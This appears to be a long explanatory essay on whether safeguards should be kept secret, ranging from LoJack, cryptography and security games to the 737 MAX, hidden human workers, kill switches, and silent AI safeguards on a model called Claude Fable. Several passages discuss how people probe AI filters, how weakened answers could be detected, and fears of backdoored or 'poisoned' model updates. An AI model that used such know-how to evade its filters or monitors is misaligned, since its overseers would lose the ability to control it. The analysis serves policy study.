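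Some thefts moved to states without LoJack. Thefts of protected cars fell by about 119 a year, while thefts of the same models in those states rose by about 22 a year, or 18% of the reduction. That share is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts by stealing cars in neighbouring states.

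The draft also reports that all the protected models had a working LoJack when new but only 40% did after three years, and that the reduction in thefts stayed about the same. A substantial chance of a tracker seems to have deterred thieves about as much as a certainty. An operator who wants to deter people may therefore need to check only some cases, provided that people know about the checks and cannot tell which cases will be checked.

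### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers made a similar division between public and secret long before LoJack. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and should do no harm if the enemy obtained it. Under this requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a password, that sets the system up for a particular user or message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

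The principle rests on how hard a secret is to replace once the enemy learns it. An army can issue a new key the same day, but replacing a design built into thousands of machines may take years. A design is also harder to protect because so many people have to know it. Publishing it allows outsiders to find mistakes its inventors missed.

In these terms, LoJack's key was the list of cars fitted with it, and the tram inspectors' key is their timetable. Both are small secrets, and leaking one does little damage. The inspectors, for example, can draw up a new timetable overnight. An operator whose safeguard works only while nobody knows it exists is in a much weaker position, because a single news story is enough to ruin the safeguard and the operator has nothing to replace it with.

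The usual reply is that secrecy can be one layer among several. Kerckhoffs wanted systems that could survive exposure, but he did not argue that their owners had to publish them. Governments keep many military ciphers secret, possibly while believing them to be as sound as public ones, so an enemy has to discover the design before attacking it. Nuclear sites likewise keep the details of their security plans secret, although the public knows they have guards.

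Secrecy is a useful extra when a safeguard has another layer of protection. An operator can test for this by imagining that the details leak tomorrow and asking whether the safeguard would still mostly work. If it wouldn't, secrecy was its only real protection, and the operator should expect to lose that protection eventually.

AI filters are an awkward case because they have no obvious key. A classifier applies the same learned rule to every request, and each visible decision reveals a little of that rule. The operator can retrain the classifier, but this takes far longer than changing a password, and the new rule will resemble the old one because the dangerous requests have not changed. The closest thing to a key is a random choice, such as which conversations staff will review. An operator could announce that it does such reviews without making them easier to avoid.

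### Secrecy in security games

Game theorists have studied the same choice with models of a defender who protects several targets and an attacker who picks one. In Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), the defender divides a budget without knowing which target the attacker values most. In this model, a defender who announces the division does at least as well as one who hides it, because the defender could also announce any division they would have chosen in secret. Announcing may also allow a better division, one that steers the attacker towards a target where an attack would do less damage.

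Bier describes where this stops applying. The model assumes a defender can divide protection as finely as she likes, but an air marshal, an armed officer who travels on some flights, cannot be split between flights. If there were enough marshals for every flight, it might be best to have them visibly armed, but when there are too few, naming the protected flights would reveal the unprotected ones, so it makes sense to keep the list secret. Secrecy can also help when attackers do not know which targets are valuable, because they may read heavy protection as a sign of value. Some hackers also choose well-defended systems for the prestige.

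Another exception is a defender who has protected the wrong things. They have good reason to keep their safeguards secret, because announcing them would direct attackers to the valuable targets that are still exposed. A preference for secrecy can therefore be a sign of a weak defence.

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where partial secrecy works best. A police station guards three districts. It loses 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if one succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains whatever the station loses. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the others.

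- If the police always show their full strength, they lose 6 on average on a one-patrol day and 1.5 on a two-patrol day.
- If they put the second patrol in plain clothes, the attacker sees one patrol every day and cannot tell which kind of day it is. He goes for A or B, and on two-patrol days he finds both guarded. The police still lose 6 on one-patrol days, but nothing on the others.

The advantage of secrecy depends on the two sides having directly opposed interests. Guo and colleagues change one number, so that the police gain 8 by stopping an attack in district C. On a two-patrol day, the police then gain 0.5 if they show both patrols and 0 if they use the disguise. Seeing both patrols pushes the attacker towards C, where the police want him to go. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is most valuable when one side's gain is close to the other's loss, which they think is true of much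 police work.

*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) describes a game of several rounds in which a defender can tell the truth about her defences, say nothing or lie. The attacker does not know whether she is strong or weak. In one set of runs, the prize is worth 20 to him, and he can expect to win about 6.7 by attacking a weak defender and 4 by attacking a strong one. If an attack costs him 2 he always attacks, and if it costs 8 he never does, so the defender gains nothing by concealment. She uses secrecy only at the costs in between, 4 and 6.

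Even there, secrecy worked because the attacker took it as a sign of strength. The strong defender said nothing to distinguish herself from the weak one. This works only if the attacker notices the silence, so it has little in common with a safeguard that nobody suspects.

Lying worked more as one would expect. A defender who found police patrols too expensive built lasting defences instead and claimed to have patrols. If the attacker learned about the real defences at the start of the next round, neither lying nor silence could help for more than one round. If he never learned about them, the lie could last through both rounds of a two-round game. Zhuang and colleagues found such outcomes "relatively rare" in their model compared with how often real defenders use secrecy and deception. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes perfectly rational players, while real attackers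 may be easier to fool.

In the plainclothes police example and in the game with several rounds, the attacker knows that the defender may be hiding something and allows for it. In Pozen's terms these are shallow secrets, so the results cannot support hiding a safeguard's existence. The models also include only attackers and defenders, so they leave out the harm secrecy does to a tram's honest passengers or an AI service's millions of ordinary users. Zhuang and colleagues mention one such harm, a loss of credibility in the long run, but leave it for later research.

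### Does the probing argument hold for AI?

Hiding a safeguard does slow attackers, because they learn how to get past a filter faster when every attempt produces a clear result. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offered this as the best argument for silence before Anthropic had given its own reasons, but found it puzzling that Anthropic had not used silent safeguards against hacking, where the danger seemed greater.

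Anthropic's later explanation, which Willison quoted, concerned the time it takes to build a visible safeguard, and this suggests an answer. If its filters for hacking and biology were already robust enough to show and the one for frontier AI development was not, secrecy compensated for an unfinished filter. Bier's defender with badly placed protection is in a similar position. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but only until the filter is ready, and finishing it takes longer without users' complaints.

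It is hard to say how long the advantage would have lasted, because Anthropic gave up the silent version within days, before anyone could learn much from experience. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* thought that a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers and would then treat them like refusals. Another doubted that, since an organisation that has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare its answers with. The second commenter has the stronger argument for the first weeks after a launch, but comparison becomes easier once other people have published results from the same model and competitors have released similar ones.

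The advantage also depends on the user. A casual misuser may take a poor answer at face value and give up, but a plain refusal would have stopped most such people anyway. Secrecy probably helps most against skilled people with little money or time, who could learn from a refusal but lack the resources for long comparisons. It helps least against a well-funded AI developer, which has both the staff and the motive to investigate. This weakens Anthropic's argument, because frontier AI development is expensive and well-funded developers were therefore the safeguard's main target.

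Ordinary users are the least likely to discover a secret safeguard, since they have no reason to investigate, so they are deceived the longest even though they aren't its target. The first commenter compared silent safeguards to the way social networks secretly reduce the reach of some people's posts, and said that such tools work only against people without the resources to detect them. That claim is too strong, because delaying a capable rival by a few months might be very useful.

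Anthropic's safeguard could also deter, since the company had published its existence. A rival who read page 13 of the system card had reason to avoid using Fable for chip design, even if the filter itself worked badly. LoJack deterred thieves through the same kind of uncertainty, because they knew about the device but not where it was. Unlike LoJack, which put off only people who were planning to steal a car, Fable's safeguard also put off safety researchers with legitimate projects.

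Someone who keeps testing a visible filter produces a series of flagged requests that the operator can act on, an advantage missing from the probing argument. In the inspection model, L is zero if a refusal has no further consequences, so it is always worth trying again unless the filter never misses. An operator can raise L by suspending accounts after repeated attempts, and can say so publicly, as OpenAI does in its warning to developers. The penalty cannot be very heavy, because attackers can open new accounts and some people will be suspended by mistake, though they can appeal.

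## Should people be told that a backup or automatic protection exists?

Operators also hide safeguards from people who have no wish to evade them. The usual reason is that people check less carefully when they know something else is checking too. Some evidence supports this, but the backup usually prevents more harm than the lost care causes. Hiding a safeguard is much harder to defend when it can take over the controls, as the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

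### Do people check less carefully when they have a backup?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would if they did it alone. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the job, and when the partner's work duplicates their own. A reliable backup often meets all three conditions.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. They asked 44 students to look for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards, and analysed data from 42 of them. The pictures were blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others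 believed they were double-checking boards after a robot arm called Panda, and saw red marks wherever it had supposedly found a defect. Panda actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had made the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects were unmarked.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, missing about 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, missing 34%. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with a robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a supervisor would not have detected the problem by timing them or asking about their effort.

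The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from five defects per student, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. Cymek and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags equally well with or without a robot partner.

These students worked after the machine, whereas a hidden backup often comes after the person. The order may matter, because someone who knows that a colleague will see her mistakes may take more care. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which describes an experiment on double inspection by people, predicted that only the second inspector would loaf. It also cites earlier studies in which people did not loaf with a moderately reliable partner and worked harder with a poor one. Staff may therefore stay more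 careful if an operator tells them how often the backup fails than if it tells them only that the backup exists.

### What a backup adds and what loafing takes away

Doubts about backups are older than AI. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure. Each guard may leave the watching to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Layers of protection may also share a weakness, so that one cause defeats them all (a common-mode error). In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and his results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that such a mechanism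 is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

Suppose a clerk misses 10% of the errors in a pile of invoices, and a program then misses 10% of the errors that reach it. Of 1,000 errors, 100 get past the clerk and 10 get past both. If the clerk finds out about the program and relaxes until she misses 25%, 25 errors get past both. Keeping the program secret therefore prevents 15 errors, but installing it prevents 75 even if the clerk knows about it.

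With a program this good, the pair can't do worse than the clerk alone, however little she checks. Even if she passed on all 1,000 errors, the program would let through only 100, the same number she used to miss by herself. But if the program misses half of the errors that reach it, a relaxed clerk and the program together let through 125, which is worse than having no program. The main danger is a weak backup that people believe is strong, and telling them its error rate would do more to prevent that than secrecy would.

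These figures apply when the clerk and the program fail independently. Suppose instead that both rely on the same out-of-date price list, so neither can detect 40 of the 1,000 errors. Each still misses 10% of all errors when the clerk is fully attentive.

| Errors that get through, out of 1,000 | Independent failures | 40 errors that both always miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 100 | 100 |
| Program added, clerk unaware of it | 10 | 44 |
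| Program added, clerk aware and missing 25% | 25 | 53 |

The shared weakness makes the program far less useful. It also makes secrecy less useful, since hiding the program now prevents nine errors instead of 15. The 40 errors get through however hard the clerk works, so the company would gain more from a program with a different price list than from keeping quiet about this one. However, telling her may let through more errors than the table shows if she relaxes mainly on the difficult invoices and the program struggles with those too.

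In the circuit-board experiment, a backup helped despite the loafing. Panda failed to mark five of 96 defects, and students working after it missed an average of 1.7 of those five. If they left its correct marks in place, fewer than two of the 96 defects went unmarked on average. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or around 19.

Secrecy also stops people from learning. If a head cook secretly re-seasons a trainee's soup, the trainee will go on making it too bland. An operator that tells people about a backup can show them what the backup caught. It can also keep them alert by recording each person's mistakes, since people loaf less when others can identify their work. Airports keep staff alert in another way, by using scanners that sometimes add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The staff know that this happens but not when.

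### The Boeing 737 MAX

The program in the invoice example starts work after the clerk has finished, whereas the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved a part of the aircraft that the pilots were also moving as they tried to fly it.

#### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Certification rules do not allow an airliner's controls to feel lighter as it approaches a stall. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high.

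Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first of the two crashes. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing also needed MCAS so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor and pilots would not need simulator training to fly it.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was high, MCAS pushed the nose down, even when the other sensor read normally.

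Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classed this as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic". A more serious class would have required a formal analysis of the effects of any single part failing. Boeing based the "major" class on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. When Boeing simulated the failure, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds but did not simulate the failure at that setting. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, and judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to cancel each one.

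#### Why Boeing did not tell pilots

In March 2016 Boeing proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s. The FAA agreed, but neither formally recorded the reasons in the minutes of their meetings. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, and that pilots would not normally encounter it. If it malfunctioned, they already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when nobody has commanded it to. There was also a rule against putting information in the manual that was "not directly related to airworthiness or not under the control of the crew".

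The argument that pilots already had a procedure is better than it looks in hindsight. Pilots could not absorb a manual that explained every piece of software on an airliner. If one procedure fixes a fault whatever its cause, a pilot in trouble needs the procedure more than the explanation, but still has to recognise that the procedure applies.

#### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because an American repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and did not stop. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

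The engineer had told the captain about the new sensor, and a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, warned the pilots that the aircraft was diving. Even with this help, MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain solved the problem by using the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The pilots then adjusted the stabiliser by hand all the way to Jakarta.

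After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or his use of the switches. KNKT attributed these omissions partly to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms and their causes were connected. He was unlikely to work that out without having heard of MCAS. The engineer in Jakarta dealt with the reported faults, did not find the bad sensor, and released the aircraft for its next flight. Boeing's silence about MCAS may therefore have left the next crew without a warning of the problem as well as without an explanation for it.

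#### Lion Air flight 610

Two other pilots took off in the same aircraft the next morning, and the stick shaker started again at lift-off. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. While the first officer read it out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in just over five minutes, and the captain brought it back up with an electric switch on his control column. He never mentioned this to the first officer. He then asked the first officer to take over the controls.

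The first officer held the switch too briefly to counteract MCAS. He was soon pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow, but the nose kept dropping. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the captain's request, killing all 189 people on board.

KNKT's account of the controls shows why the crew struggled to identify the problem. Each use of the electric switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. The pilots could have recovered by holding the switch until they had undone the whole movement, by leaving it alone so that MCAS did not reset, or by using the cutout switches. Repeated short presses were the worst response, because each one let MCAS push the nose down again from a lower starting point. The crew could not have known this from their manual or training.

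The fault didn't look like the runaway stabiliser pilots had learned about, because a runaway stabiliser moves continuously and MCAS kept stopping and starting. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted an electric nose-down movement, but Boeing had made this feature inactive whenever MCAS was operating.

Besides not knowing about the protection, the pilots were missing an alarm. The MAX was supposed to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this after the MAX had entered service, decided it was not a safety problem, and planned to fix it in a later update. A pilot trained on the older 737 could reasonably have assumed that no message meant the sensors agreed.

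#### The second crash

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the runaway stabiliser procedure and information about MCAS. Many pilots were angry that they had not heard of the system before. In November 2018 American Airlines pilots told visiting Boeing officials that they deserved to know what was on their aircraft. One official replied that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information.

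Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia's transport minister told reporters that the left sensor failed immediately after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control (Africanews, 2022). All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

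The Ethiopian crew should have known more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew did. Ethiopia's investigators criticised the lack of documentation on the system, but the NTSB, the American accident investigator, called that criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches, the step that had saved the flight from Denpasar, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They seem to have switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

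This makes it hard to argue that a paragraph in the manual would have prevented the first crash. Knowing that MCAS exists is different from having practised what to do when it fails, and by the time a crew understands the problem, the aircraft may be going too fast for the remedy to work. KNKT made the modest claim that the Lion Air pilots "should have been made aware of MCAS" because knowing about it would have improved their chances.

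#### What the investigators concluded

KNKT listed nine contributing factors, which Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, summarises as faulty design and certification, poor maintenance and pilot error. The first officer had struggled with checklists and aircraft handling in training. The crew never declared an emergency, and air traffic control kept giving them new headings while they tried to work out what was wrong. Above all, KNKT found that Boeing should not have let such a hazard depend on one sensor.

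Investigators agreed less about Ethiopian 302. The Ethiopian report blamed Boeing alone, and French and American investigators both criticised it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). All three countries accepted that MCAS had played a central part, but they disagreed, mainly about how much the crew's actions had contributed.

On this evidence, each emergency started with a bad sensor and a design that relied on it. Boeing's silence about MCAS did not start either one, but it weakened the last defence against the design's flaws, which was a crew able to work out what was happening. Boeing has since changed how MCAS uses its sensors, and in 2020 Congress passed a law on disclosing such systems.

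### Protections that can take control

People who diagnose a fault work back from what they observe to causes they know about. If a hidden protection is one of the causes, they will blame something else for its effects, and what they do to fix the problem may trigger the protection again. Paying closer attention does not solve this. The Lion Air captain kept correcting the aircraft's nose for five minutes without discovering what was moving it.

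The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose an engineer is using an agent to repair her company's website, and the agent's operator runs a hidden program that reverses any change it classifies as dangerous. She sees a repair disappear, assumes the agent made a mistake and tells it to try again. The program reverses that repair too. If the program is at fault, she may spend all night looking for the problem in the agent's work. If the log included the line "change reversed by safety program", she would know where the problem was.

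The operator can keep the program's detection rules secret without making her job much harder. But she needs to know that the program exists, what it can change, how to tell when it has acted, and how to stop it or reach someone who can. The operator has to tell her this before anything goes wrong, because someone dealing with an emergency has little time to read, as the first officer found with his checklist.

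The risk that people will take less care is a weak reason to hide a protection that intervenes automatically. Some pilots might be slightly less careful about stalls if they knew that MCAS would push the nose down for them. But that only slightly increases a risk they have trained for, while a malfunction in a hidden protection puts them in an emergency they have never heard of. The balance is different for a backup that only checks finished work, because its failures let mistakes through but don't interfere with anyone's attempts to correct them.

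### People behind apparently automatic systems

Sometimes the hidden backup is a person and the visible worker is a machine, which gets the credit for what the person does.

#### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the system eliminated "human order taking" and had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found these statements misleading (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

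From September 2022, Presto installed units that ran on its own technology. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and typed in the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. Workers entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders. The 95% figure meant only that the restaurant's own employees had not stepped in.

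Presto's managers knew the wording was a problem. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors when the AI was doing "NONE of the work". A stock analyst who followed Presto thought "non-intervention" meant that no human was involved, and learned otherwise only from a filing in November 2023, after the SEC had started investigating. The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but took the company's poor finances into account and imposed no fine.

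The SEC's case was about investors, but a restaurant manager who believed the same figure could have scheduled too few staff. Suppose her restaurant takes 100 orders an hour at lunchtime. She expects five to need help, so she keeps one employee free for them. If the connection to the remote workers fails, the advanced version needs help with about 70 orders and the original version with all 100. She could not have discovered this by watching the system on days when the connection worked.

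Hidden workers also distort comparisons between products. If a competitor truthfully reported that its software handled 60% of orders alone, that figure would look much worse than Presto's 95%.

#### Remote staff for robotaxis

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles about the staff who assist those vehicles remotely. All seven use such staff. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, few members of the public knew this before the inquiry. When a vehicle's software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked road, the staff generally give it guidance, but the software still does the steering and braking. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

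Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, disclosed having about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. Half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. None of the seven companies in the article would say how often their staff help.

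Waymo's staffing figures imply that if all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and each assistant helps one at a time, a vehicle can receive on average at most 84 seconds of help an hour, or about 2% of its driving time. This rules out an arrangement like Presto's, in which people did most of the work. But the figures don't show how often the vehicles get stuck. If a typical question takes 20 seconds to answer, the average vehicle could need help four times an hour or almost never.

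The rate could mislead if published alone, which gives the companies a possible defence for withholding it. A cautious vehicle that often requests help may be safer than one that takes more risks and rarely requests it, and a company under pressure to publish a low rate might make its vehicles request help less. But that is a reason to publish the rate with an explanation of what kind of help the vehicles requested and what they would have done without it.

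The companies also say that their vehicles can drive safely without assistance and will reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Unlike the program in the invoice example, which could only catch errors, a remote assistant can also introduce them.

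A passenger on an ordinary day may not care how her robotaxi divides the work between software and people, since she is paying for the whole service, but a city planning for emergencies has more reason to ask. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 1,000 vehicles need help from remote assistants at the same moment. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 210 a minute, so the last vehicle would wait nearly five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Officials who had seen the vehicles only in normal traffic would have no reason to expect such a delay.

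## Can a buyer know whether a system has a hidden kill switch?

A supplier can prove that a hidden kill switch exists by pressing it, but has no comparable way to prove that there isn't one. A buyer may therefore remain suspicious for years without any evidence, and even an honest supplier may be unable to end that suspicion. City officials who want to know how often people help a robotaxi are in a better position, because they only need to persuade the company to publish its records.

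### Why absence is hard to prove

A hospital that buys infusion pumps may worry that the manufacturer can shut them off. If an engineer finds code that stops the pumps on command, she knows there is a kill switch, but if she finds nothing, she knows only that there isn't one in the places she looked. She would not learn much more by running the pumps for a year, because an unused switch doesn't affect how they behave.

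A buyer can't find a hidden kill switch by trying every possible command. If the switch responds only to a secret 64-bit code, there are about 18 billion billion codes to try. At a million a second, that would take more than 580,000 years.

A search that finds nothing should still lower a buyer's suspicion, and should lower it more if the search was likely to find any switch that existed. The table shows this for three buyers with different starting suspicions. In the table, a thorough inspection finds an existing switch 80% of the time, a quick test finds one only 5% of the time, and neither raises false alarms.

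| Buyer's estimate that a switch exists | After a clean quick test | After a clean thorough inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |

The quick test barely changes how likely any of the three buyers thinks a hidden kill switch is. After the thorough inspection, the first buyer has almost no worry left, but the third still thinks the system is more likely than not to have a switch. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, so a clean report may not settle a dispute between a supplier and a buyer who already distrusts the supplier.

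The term "kill switch" can mislead buyers, because a supplier can stop a system without any part or code made for that purpose. A supplier that can send software updates to a machine can send one that stops it. If the system runs on the supplier's own computers, as most AI services do, the supplier can shut off the service. A supplier can therefore say truthfully that it has installed no kill switch and still be able to stop its product. A buyer will learn more by asking who could stop the system, and how.

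### Trains, buses and chips

#### Newag's trains

In 2022 a Polish workshop called SPS was servicing Impuls trains for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. Newag, which built the trains, had competed for the work. SPS followed the manual, but afterwards several trains would not move, and their computers reported no fault. SPS hired three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector, who extracted and studied the trains' software.

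In December 2023 the researchers reported finding undisclosed code that locked the trains under certain conditions. One version contained the coordinates of several repair workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and immobilised a train that had spent at least ten days at one of them. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of controls in the driver's cab that released the lock. They found similar code in other railways' trains.

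Newag denied ever putting anything in its software to cause deliberate failures. It called the accusations slander that served a competitor, and suggested that someone else had altered the software. It sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and a court in Warsaw began hearing the case in August 2024. Polish prosecutors opened their own investigation. At the end of 2024 the researchers were still defending themselves, and no court had decided who wrote the code.

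The evidence that the code existed is strong, because the researchers described the conditions that triggered it in detail and used what they learned to get trains running again. The evidence about who wrote it is less direct. Finding similar code in several railways' trains makes tampering by a single workshop unlikely, but the courts have to decide whether Newag was responsible. The railway and SPS found the code only because it had already stopped trains, and nobody would have had a reason to look if every train had gone to Newag for servicing.

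#### Yutong's buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, checked two electric buses for hidden kill switches before anything had gone wrong. It examined their electronics in a disused mine, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other an older one from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that, in theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. It reported no code written for that purpose and no sign that Yutong had ever tried. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

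Yutong replied that it obeyed the law wherever its vehicles ran and used the data only for maintenance and improvements. Even if true, this does not contradict Ruter's finding about what Yutong could do. Many news reports called what Ruter found a kill switch. A car company that updates its vehicles remotely may have similar power over them, but buyers seem to worry about this mainly when they distrust the manufacturer or its government.

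#### Nvidia's chips

China began questioning Nvidia with less evidence than in either of these cases. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or remotely disabled.

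Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and should not have any. He argued that a permanent switch in the hardware would create a weakness that hackers could exploit, unlike the "find my phone" feature, which is optional and controlled by the owner.

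He gives a good reason for Nvidia not to build a kill switch, but that doesn't prove Nvidia hasn't built one. A chip with billions of transistors is much harder to inspect than a bus, and a Chinese buyer could examine only the chips it had received. Chinese officials also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so they had reason to cast doubt on the H20 whether or not they believed the allegation. American proposals to track chips made the suspicion more plausible, even though they applied only to the future.

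### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 a dispute of this kind about an AI model reached two American courts. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

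On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and he announced that he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to exclude suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He formally did so on 3 March. Anthropic publicly offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the changeover took. Because Hegseth had acted under two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

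#### The alleged switch

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

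Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a declaration of his own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out his main points:

- Anthropic hands a model over to the department or its main contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- It cannot see what the department's staff type into the model.
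- An installed model does not change. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it.
- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

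The government did not rebut this. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk of updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Ramasamy worked for Anthropic, and nobody independent tested what he said. But the department ran the systems and could have looked for a connection to Anthropic, so its failure to contradict him is good evidence that there was none. The government had since shifted its concern to a poisoned update, which is much harder to check for. Nobody could fully rule one out, and the same concern applied to every supplier of AI models.

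At the appeals court's hearing on 19 May 2026, the government raised the possibility that Claude had restrictions the government didn't know about. Anthropic could list the restrictions it had built in, but it could not prove that the list was complete. A few weeks later, Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5 without announcing it. This showed that a supplier can restrict a model without its users noticing, although Anthropic was running the model on its own service.

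#### The ruling in California

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the department had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law.

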